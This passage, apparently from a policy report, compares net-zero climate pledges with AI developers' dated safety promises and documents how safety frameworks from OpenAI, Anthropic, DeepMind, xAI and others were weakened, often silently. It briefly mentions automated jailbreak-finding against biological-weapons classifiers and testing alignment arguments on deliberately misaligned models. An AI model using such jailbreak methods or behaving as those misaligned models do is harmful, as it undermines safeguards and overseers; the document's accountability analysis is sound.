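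Dietz and Hastreiter tested that more directly. They tracked companies before and after adopting a net-zero pledge and compared them with similar companies that had not yet adopted one. They matched the companies on size, emissions, industry, region and how well they already managed climate issues, and the main matched sample had 906 companies. If the pledges worked quickly, emissions should have fallen faster at the companies that adopted them.

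Emissions seemed to fall a little faster after companies adopted pledges, particularly two to three years later, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. On basic climate management, companies with pledges did not improve relative to the others, because the others were catching up. They did improve on more demanding practices, often starting shortly before the announcement.

That last result counts against the view that the pledges were purely for show, since a company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to prepare. It also makes it harder to credit the pledges with the improvement. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the pledges are neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative. Their results are averages, so some companies may have done a great deal and others nothing.

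Decoupling also doesn't easily explain why companies weaken pledges in public. If a promise has no effect on the business, a company can leave it on its website until the deadline. bp and Shell drew months of criticism for revising theirs, which suggests that the old targets had begun to constrain them, if only in what they could tell investors.

### When changing the plan is rational

A weakened promise may need no special explanation, because companies learn things over ten or thirty years, and a sensible company changes its plans when the facts change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that missing a target can be the right business decision, for example after a shock such as the pandemic. Companies would also promise much less if they could never revise a promise.

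Some flexibility is good for the climate as well as for Northfield. Suppose Northfield thinks there is an even chance that clean power will be cheap by 2030. If it is cheap, Northfield can afford a 42% cut, and otherwise only 20%. If it can never revise its promise, it will cautiously promise 20%. If its promise can depend on the price of power, it will promise either 42% or 20%, for an average cut of 31%.

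But Northfield can get that flexibility without keeping a general right to change its mind. It can say at the start what price would count as cheap and what it will do in either case. Kydland and Prescott make the same point in a footnote, where they say a plan can allow for uncertainty by making each decision depend on facts that people will be able to observe. Such a plan doesn't solve their problem, because a government will still be tempted to abandon it after others have acted.

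Nobody can list every event that might matter over thirty years, so some later revisions will always be reasonable. But Northfield gains by claiming that clean power is expensive even when it isn't. If outsiders can't check the claim, a promised 42% cut with an escape clause may become a 20% cut whatever clean power costs, after the company has already received credit for 42%. Tying the clause to a published price index would prevent this because outsiders could check it, but a condition like bp's "supportive government policies" would not.

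If companies were mainly responding to new facts, they should raise their targets after good news as well as lower them after bad news. PwC found that more companies raised their climate goals in 2025 than lowered them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies always back out of pledges when they can. But a company with a good reason to revise a target has no reason to do it silently, so new facts probably explain a large share of the open revisions and a much smaller share of the silent ones.

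### Does a distant deadline do harm by itself?

The limited evidence weakly suggests that companies with longer targets cut emissions faster, the opposite of what we would expect if distance were the main problem. Among 1,335 companies that described their targets to CDP between 2010 and 2013, a target five years longer was associated with emissions falling about 0.6 percentage points a year faster, though the result was only marginally significant. The average target in that sample ran for seven and a half years, so we can infer little from it about promises for 2050.

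Harder targets don't seem to be the problem either. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies with more difficult carbon targets completed a larger share of them. Jiang and colleagues found no link between ambition and failure among the 2020 targets. These results are compatible because the first study measured how much of a target companies completed, and the second measured whether they met it.

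Neither finding shows that a company would do better if someone made its target longer or harder. Companies that have already found a way to cut emissions can safely choose demanding targets, and those planning to rebuild their factories need long ones. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) found that companies that made commitments went on to cut their emissions further, but this doesn't show that the commitments caused the cuts. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers would have to compare companies with the same plans but different deadlines, which is difficult because companies choose their plans and deadlines together.

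The consulting firm McKinsey reports in *On target* that industries on track for their 2020–25 targets mostly stay on track later, with four exceptions: transport, fossil fuels, hospitality, and healthcare and biopharmaceuticals. In transport and fossil fuels, the later cuts need technology that isn't ready, such as alternative fuels for aircraft. These are projections rather than results, but they suggest that a distant target is risky mainly when a company doesn't yet know how to meet it.

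Companies also miss short deadlines. Those in SBTi's campaign had less than five years to submit net-zero targets, and many did not, even though they only had to write a plan. Companies also missed many of their 2025 egg pledges, although the technology was old and campaigners were monitoring them.

Distant deadlines seem to weaken pledges mostly by leaving more time for other things to go wrong. Over thirty years a company will change its managers several times, and its suppliers or its government may not deliver what it was counting on. Discounting also makes a distant cost look small enough to promise. A shorter deadline reduces those risks, but when the cost comes due, the company still weighs it against the chance that anyone will notice a broken promise.

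## Promises with dates made by AI developers

AI developers have made only a few dated promises, and most had much shorter deadlines than climate targets. The shortest deadline was six weeks, for Anthropic to write an internal report, and the longest was four years, for OpenAI to solve a research problem. A typical 2020 emissions target ran for about eight years. If distant deadlines were the main reason pledges slip, we would expect AI developers to have kept nearly all of these promises.

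### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on *superalignment*, its name for making sure AI systems do what people intend even when the systems are much more capable than people. It set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which AI researchers need for nearly every experiment.

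The team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team's four-year goal isn't due until July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't missed it yet.

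OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%, so it is hard to say how far short it fell. Read literally, the promise was for a fifth of the compute the company had in July 2023, much as an emissions target refers to a base year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units then and doubled its supply every year. The team's 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year and little more than 1% after four. It was also unclear whether the team would have 20 units throughout the four years or a total of 20 spread across them. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team a small and shrinking share of its chips, although headlines often shortened the promise to 20% of OpenAI's computing power.

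OpenAI's compute pledge probably slipped because the company got credit for it in July 2023, but each later request from Leike's team was for chips that could have trained or run a product. Managers leaving can't explain the slip, since Leike was complaining about compute before he left.

### The White House commitments

In the same month, OpenAI and six other companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The White House announced that companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately", but no individual step had a deadline.

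In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on what each had publicly shown by the end of 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a company one point for every yes they found in its own publications.

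The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary practices were closer to the commitments from the start. If so, the high scores aren't evidence that the commitments changed what those companies did.

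Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The study gives that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, once with no points and once with full marks.

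Vague wording made the commitments hard to score. Companies committed to "protecting children", for example, without saying what would count. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Under the same wording, another scorer could reasonably have refused the point. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%, compared with about half if they had each tossed a coin. The researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause of their disagreements.

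A company could score low without breaking its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. It might protect its weights well without saying how, since describing its defences could help a thief. But the scoring was lenient enough that modest steps could earn a point. The 53% therefore measures what companies chose to disclose, and may be higher or lower than what they did.

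### Safety frameworks due by the Paris summit

The next promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the companies had just under nine months.

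*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists every company with a published framework. Comparing that list with the sixteen signatories shows which of them had not published one.

| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the summit (9) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft by the summit and a final version late (1) | xAI |
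| Published nothing (6) | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Four more companies signed on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). Magic already had a framework and Nvidia has since published one, but the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai have not published one. In November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no framework (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted only twelve developers with frameworks in September 2026, so the companies that missed the deadline by a year seem unlikely to publish one.

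The deadline seems to have prompted the others. In September 2024 *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve announced theirs in 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February. Some of these companies would probably have written a framework eventually, but the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

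The promise to publish a framework didn't depend on having a model that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and Naver and Cohere published theirs without being among the leading developers. Samsung or IBM might still say that it didn't publish because it had no such model, since the commitments apply only to those models.

Publishing on time was the easiest part of the promise. The Seoul text also required companies to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, and none in those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten had left at least one part of the commitment unfulfilled, and none received a grade above B-. Stelling and colleagues later scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management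 practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

Six of sixteen companies, or 38%, failed to publish anything, close to the 41% of companies in SBTi's campaign that promised a net-zero target and never submitted one. Sixteen companies are too few for the similarity to mean much, but both promises only required companies to produce a document.

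### xAI's final framework

In February 2025, xAI published an eight-page draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, which made it due on 10 May. The company missed that date, as the Midas Project pointed out and 512 Pixels reported in *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. The framework it eventually published is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline (xAI, 2025).

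During the 102-day delay, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, and Fortune (2025) reported that the model lacked a safety report. The framework was meant to govern how xAI handles the risks of its most capable models, so the delay mattered more than its length suggests. The finished framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which leaves the company free not to use them. xAI (2026) has since issued another framework, effective 30 June 2026.

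Few of the usual excuses for missing a climate target apply to xAI. It had set the deadline itself, already had a draft, and didn't need a supplier or a government to finish it.

### Anthropic's testing interval

Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. Regular tests are useful even when a company isn't training a new model, because better prompts and tools can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and on the same day it lengthened the interval to six months.

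The three days hardly matter, but the longer interval weakens the promise. In the earlier invented example, a developer's best model gained 2.5 points a month on a test of dangerous knowledge. At that rate, it could gain 7.5 points between quarterly tests and 15 between half-yearly ones. At twice that rate, it could gain 30 points in six months, enough to go from 20 to the threshold of 50 between tests.

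Anthropic said that the extra days had helped its testers draw out more of the models' abilities, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This is a good kind of reason because it concerns how well the tests work and not only their cost. A rushed test that misses a dangerous ability may be worse than a later one that finds it. But doubling the interval is a large correction for a three-day overrun. Anthropic could have allowed itself a short grace period, or run a quick test every three months and a thorough one every six.

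Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that it finished its tests late, since outsiders had no way of knowing. In the same review, it acknowledged that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in its policy, because its methods couldn't confidently predict a model's abilities that far ahead. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to keep better track of whether it was following them.

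### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's most detailed set of dated promises is its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it introduced in February 2026 alongside the policy that dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic publicly logs changes to the roadmap's goals, and its *Previous goals* preserves their earlier wording. The table shows the seven goals Anthropic had closed by the end of October, with their original deadlines.

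| Goal | Original deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Began two; logged as complete on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic announced on 5 May that it would set no follow-up goal |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, and estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
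| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks worldwide | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that can show which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built by the deadline |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty together | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

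The jailbreak goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system and tested it on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions it had given people in its bounty programme. Across the 24 pairings of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In February Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach this goal. Anthropic judged the result itself and has not yet published the detailed account it plans, but the comparison is specific enough for outsiders to question.

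Anthropic also kept its promise on data retention, though the public got little from it. It had promised that within six weeks of the report it would either set a new goal or announce that there wouldn't be one. It announced that there wouldn't be one, explaining that other internal processes would continue the work. A promise in this form is nearly impossible to break, because the company can keep it by announcing that it will do nothing further.

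Ten days before the security project was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months. It wanted to move staff to a broader security upgrade that it thought would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that networks isolated from outside connections would be feasible within one or two years. Both reasons concern the project's value, and Anthropic gave them publicly before the deadline. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the broader upgrade made up for the delay, because success only requires completing "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and Anthropic redacts parts of the public Roadmap for security reasons.

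By the new deadline, Anthropic had listed the controls it needed and built working prototypes, which was more than the first phase required. But it had done little on physical security, which the project was also meant to cover. "Broadly achieved" seems fair, though a stricter grader might have said "partly achieved".

Anthropic counted a document called the Advanced AI Framework as meeting the policy goal. It logged the goal as complete a week after the deadline but didn't give the document's publication date in that entry, so it is unclear whether the document was also late. The goal called for "ambitious" proposals without saying what would qualify, so outsiders could check only the date.

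The alignment goal went worst, and Anthropic retired it eighteen days after the deadline with some parts unfinished. The company had kept the Constitution public and up to date, and had used interpretability (methods for examining what happens inside a model) as promised. It had also tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had been more confident about the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, which seem to include this testing.

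Anthropic had also promised to check a sample of its training data against the Constitution. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. That result was new information, and it makes little sense to keep running a check that finds nothing new. But the check may still find something in the next model's training data.

Anthropic kept one part of the alignment goal, a plan to update the public Constitution within 90 days, but in July it changed when the 90 days begin. They used to begin when Anthropic updated the text internally, and now begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revised the Constitution on 1 January and first deployed such a model on 1 June, the public could wait until the end of August instead of the start of April. Anthropic logged the change and called it a clarification.

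Anthropic met four of the seven goals by their original dates, if we allow the first an extra day. It postponed one, fell short on another and may have been a week late with the policy proposals. This is a respectable record for research and security work, although two of the four successes required only choosing projects and writing a report. Anthropic removed nothing from the Roadmap without logging it, whereas 320 companies stopped reporting on their 2020 emissions targets.

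The main weakness is that Anthropic sets the goals, chooses the tests and grades the results. It says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", and each time it changed or dropped a goal, it gave a different reason. Outsiders can't tell whether a company chose not to finish something or couldn't. All full-time employees and the board can read the unredacted Roadmap, so a false claim of success would at least be risky. Anthropic has also begun to embed independent evaluators in the company and could ask them to grade the goals.

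The Roadmap's close deadlines make it much easier to judge than a promise for 2050, but they also make delays more serious. Anthropic thinks its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. If that forecast is right, a delay of four and a half months uses up much of its remaining time to prepare.

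Five goals remain open:

- **15 December 2026:** publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded independent evaluators.
- **1 January 2027:** build a system that can investigate attempted cyberattacks with little or no human involvement.
- **1 January 2027:** keep central records of all critical AI development inside the company, and use AI to search them for security threats and other worrying behaviour.
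- **15 January 2027:** publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided not to.
- **1 July 2027:** complete most of the broader security upgrade.

Anthropic had logged no further changes by 24 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company had since delayed its latest frontier model for six weeks to work on protections. The delay adds another date to watch in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

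## How AI safety frameworks have been rewritten

Anthropic logs every change to its Roadmap goals and keeps the old wording online. But developers' promises about what they will do with a dangerous model are mostly in their safety frameworks, and developers have often revised those without telling readers which commitments changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment and checked each change against the developer's explanation. When developers changed an existing commitment, they weakened it three times out of four. They clearly announced just over a third of all their changes.

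### Comparing two versions of a framework

Zhu collected 43 files covering the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had published only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions, and Zhu's main analysis traces twelve of them. Of the seven revisions left out, five were Anthropic's and came with a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, so readers could already see what had changed.

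Zhu defined a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is "must" or only "may". Zhu then looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether it was unchanged, stronger, weaker or gone. Some commitments had moved to a separate document or a list of non-binding recommendations, and Zhu counted these as weakened. Commitments with no counterpart in the old version counted as additions.

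Zhu counted only *material* changes, which alter what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who is involved, how strongly it binds, what the developer must disclose or what it must do as a result. If a developer promises to test for several dangers, "including" cyberattacks, and later drops cyberattacks from the list, the change is material because the developer had promised to cover everything it named. If it had mentioned cyberattacks only "for example", the change would not count. When an edit strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

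Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu classed the change as *announced*. If the account named the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but left the direction or substance unclear, the change was *partially announced*. Otherwise it was *silent*. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the interval changed but not that it doubled, so the change is partially announced.

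Let *A*, *P* and *S* be the numbers of announced, partially announced and silent changes in a revision. The *silent revision rate* has two forms:

strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision made 27 material changes. The company announced 14 of them, partially announced 10, and didn't announce 3. A reader can't learn what happened to the commitment in 13 of the 27 changes (48%, the strict rate), and gets no hint of the change in 3 (11%, the lenient rate).

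### How much of a framework survives a revision

The table gives Zhu's counts for the twelve revisions, starting with the one that weakened the largest share of existing commitments. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the counts.

| Revision | Existing commitments | Weakened, removed or moved out | Strengthened | Added | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
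| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (Feb 2026) | 69 | 56 (81%) | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (Apr 2025) | 41 | 30 (73%) | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (Jul 2026) | 17 | 11 (65%) | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (Oct 2024) | 73 | 47 (64%) | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (Sep 2025) | 33 | 17 (52%) | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| xAI (Jun 2026) | 48 | 24 (50%) | 10 | 10 | No account | No account |
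| xAI (Aug 2025) | 42 | 17 (40%) | 10 | 7 | No account | No account |
| Microsoft (Feb 2026) | 40 | 9 (23%) | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (Apr 2026) | 49 | 11 (22%) | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (Apr 2026) | 39 | 6 (15%) | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| xAI draft (Feb 2025) | 42 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 0 | No account | No account |
| xAI (Dec 2025) | 43 | 1 (2%) | 3 | 5 | No account | No account |

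Of the 536 existing commitments in the table, developers weakened, removed or moved out 230 (43%), strengthened about 14% and left 43% as they were. Those 230 make up 75% of the 306 commitments that developers materially changed.

The 43% is probably too high as a forecast for the next revision, because the study leaves out most of Anthropic's small revisions. Zhu traced one of these separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found that Anthropic had weakened 4 of 60 existing commitments. The rule for mixed edits also raises the figure. Without the 54 changes that both weakened and strengthened a commitment, developers weakened about a third of existing commitments.

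The revisions differ too much for an average to describe any of them well. Anthropic weakened 81% of its commitments in the revision that removed its pause commitment. DeepMind weakened about half of its commitments in September 2025, but in a revision seven months later it strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

Meta added 57 commitments in April 2026, more than its framework had previously contained. The 75% excludes additions. If they count as improvements, the twelve revisions made about 250 improvements and 230 weakenings, which is a fair reason not to read the study as a record of steady decline. But a third of the additions are Meta's, and their number doesn't show whether they make up for what Meta gave up. In the same revision, Meta changed its response to a model with a "high" level of risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The study counts that as one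 weakening, the same as Microsoft's change to how often it discusses improvements.

### What developers told their readers

Developers published some account of what had changed for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is 64% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu calculated no rate for them. Counting all 88 of xAI's changes as unannounced would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

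Developers were less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So developers hinted at both kinds of change about equally often, but when they weakened a commitment they were more likely to leave out the direction of the change.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that specialists inside an organisation each see only part of what it is doing. The people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and miss smaller edits under each theme. That explains why the accounts are incomplete, but not why they are vaguer about weakenings. The second explanation, decoupling, would explain that vagueness: organisations display a policy to outsiders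 while acting differently. The lenient figures count somewhat against deliberate concealment, since a developer that wanted to hide its weakenings would have done better not to mention them.

A long explanation of a framework's changes can still omit many of them. Stelling and colleagues cite the "extensive public reasoning" that accompanied Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that developers can revise their frameworks more openly. That account was more than 14,000 words long, but it did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes and gave no hint of 27 of them. One was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the baseline. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 had the lowest silent rate of all,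 meaning the smallest share of material changes with no hint given.

The strict rate tended to be lower when a developer's account contained more separate items. This is weak evidence because there were only eight revisions, and the link almost disappears once the number of items is divided by the number of changes. A redline is more reliable than a written account. When Anthropic issued version 3.1, it described two updates to the text and wrote that neither would "significantly change the substance of the policy". Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. The redline marked all five, but the written summaries did not identify two of them. Readers of the redline would still have had to pick the five out of 15 marked passages, some of which changed only the version number or a date.

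Developers have also replaced files without changing the version number. By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework, then less than two months old, with an edited file that was also labelled version 1.1. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the text no longer applied to a model that only equalled the best existing ones.

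### How far to trust the counts

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who checked the coding. A Claude model first coded all 710 rows, and Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. The same model then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs differed from the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model recoded the disputed rows without access to the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

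These checks show that language models apply Zhu's rules fairly consistently, but not that a lawyer or a policy researcher would read the frameworks the same way. All the models also came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study, although the results don't make it look good.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The models' answers agreed closely on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but less closely on whether it was announced or partially announced. On that question, agreement for the two other Claude models was about 0.6 on the usual measure, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The measure's inventor recommends a minimum of 0.667. During re-checking, the share of weakenings fell from 77% to 75% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

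The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides a document. If a section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the rate falls to 49%. Nobody has calculated the same rate for other industries' standards, so we don't know whether 64% is unusual.

### Three changes in wording

The following examples, about a threshold, outsiders' access to models, and security, show what it means for a commitment to become weaker, which is hard to tell from the counts alone.

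| Developer | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress "substantially", "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | A model that "has been used" to speed up AI progress "substantially", compared with "historical rates" |
| OpenAI | "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release needs it |
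| Anthropic | Security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders |

DeepMind's threshold is meant to identify models that can accelerate AI research. In September 2025, DeepMind removed the example figure of 2x, which left it to decide how much acceleration is substantial. It also replaced the fixed baseline of 2020 to 2024 with the vaguer "historical rates". Suppose AI progressed at 1 unit a year from 2020 to 2024, then at 1.5 units a year. Under the old example, the threshold was about 2 units a year. If "historical rates" include the faster years, the same doubling could require up to 3. Companies with emissions targets get a similar benefit when they move the base year to one with higher emissions.

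DeepMind also removed "can", which may matter more than the number. Under the old wording, a model that could double the pace of research met the threshold even if nobody had yet used it that way. Under the new wording, someone must have done so first, which makes the threshold a poor trigger for safeguards that should be ready beforehand. DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", so Zhu coded the change as partially announced.

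Dropping the 2x makes the threshold harder for outsiders to contest, because they have little basis for disputing whether AI progress has accelerated "substantially" but could dispute whether it has doubled. There was some reason to drop it, since it was only an example and it isn't obvious how to measure the speed of AI progress. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold, for AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". About five weeks later Anthropic had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall and not the productivity of researchers, but it did so by defining the number better instead of removing it.

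In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, OpenAI promised outsiders access to deepen the testing of its most advanced models. In version 2, OpenAI decides whether outside testing is needed. Stelling and colleagues quote a further condition on outside tests of its safeguards, that "high quality third-party testing is available". Neither the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog nor its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions the change, though the announcement advertises "stronger requirements" for reducing risks to an acceptable level. Because a developer runs its own danger tests and judges the results, access for outsiders is one of the few checks on whether it has declared a threshold crossed when it should. A government that is refused access can no longer cite a promise, although OpenAI can still grant access and wrote in August 2026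 that it intended to involve external organisations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the range of insiders (people with legitimate access, such as employees) that the ASL-3 security standard is required to protect against. The standard used to exclude only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, including those a government had bribed, planted or blackmailed. It now excludes anyone who is either. As a result, it no longer covers an expert engineer who steals a model's weights to sell them, or an ordinary employee whom a foreign government blackmails.

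Version 2.2, which narrowed the ASL-3 standard, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic published a redline and described the change accurately on its website, though it called the change "a minor revision". Its plans for ASL-3 had also included several measures against insiders, such as limiting employees' access to the weights.

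Charitably, preparing to apply the standard may have forced Anthropic to work out which attackers it could stop. That would be useful to know, but it only shows how hard the promise was to keep, and a stolen model is just as dangerous if the thief is an employee. Anthropic could have kept the old standard and disclosed that it had not yet met it, as it had done seven months earlier when its tests were late. Of the three edits, this one most resembles a company weakening a climate pledge as the deadline approaches.

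### From "will" to "may"

Two developers issued new versions of their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the researchers could compare the old and new texts. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give some outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also said xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, while the August version says "we may notify". These changes lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, incident escalation and information sharing.

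DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025. It had promised to update its *safety cases* (structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable) in response to further testing and new information about threats. Under the new text, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". DeepMind also substituted a single definition for two cyberattack thresholds that each had a numerical benchmark, and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy a model. Zhu found that DeepMind had replaced the names of three decision-making councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

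These revisions were less one-sided than a list of weakened commitments suggests. Zhu counted ten strengthened commitments in xAI's August framework and seven in DeepMind's September one, and both frameworks also added new ones. Stelling and colleagues also warn that a developer might improve its practices while simplifying what it publishes, though outsiders can't hold a company to practices it hasn't described.

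Assessments of frameworks can quickly go out of date when the frameworks change. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% for how clearly it specified when it would test its models, because it used both a time interval and a measure of growth. Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months, or whenever a model's performance had increased sixfold. Most developers scored 10% or less. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy then dropped the rule that required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. In July 2026 Naver replaced its schedule with an assessment before launch and further tests afterwards. The researchers had calculated that a developer that copied the best clause from each of its peers would score 54%, three times the median, but that score included Anthropic's clause on when to test,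 which is no longer in its policy.

A company can also replace a weak but specific promise with a vague one. Until June 2026, xAI promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That is an undemanding standard, but anyone with access to the model could check whether the model met it. xAI replaced it with general criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.

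### What the law requires of a revision

Under California's SB-53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material modification". In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, and explain in an accompanying changelog how and why the framework changed.

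Neither rule requires a developer to list every commitment it has altered. DeepMind could meet a duty to explain its changes by writing that it had sharpened its thresholds, without disclosing that it had removed the 2x figure. Emissions disclosure laws have a similar gap.

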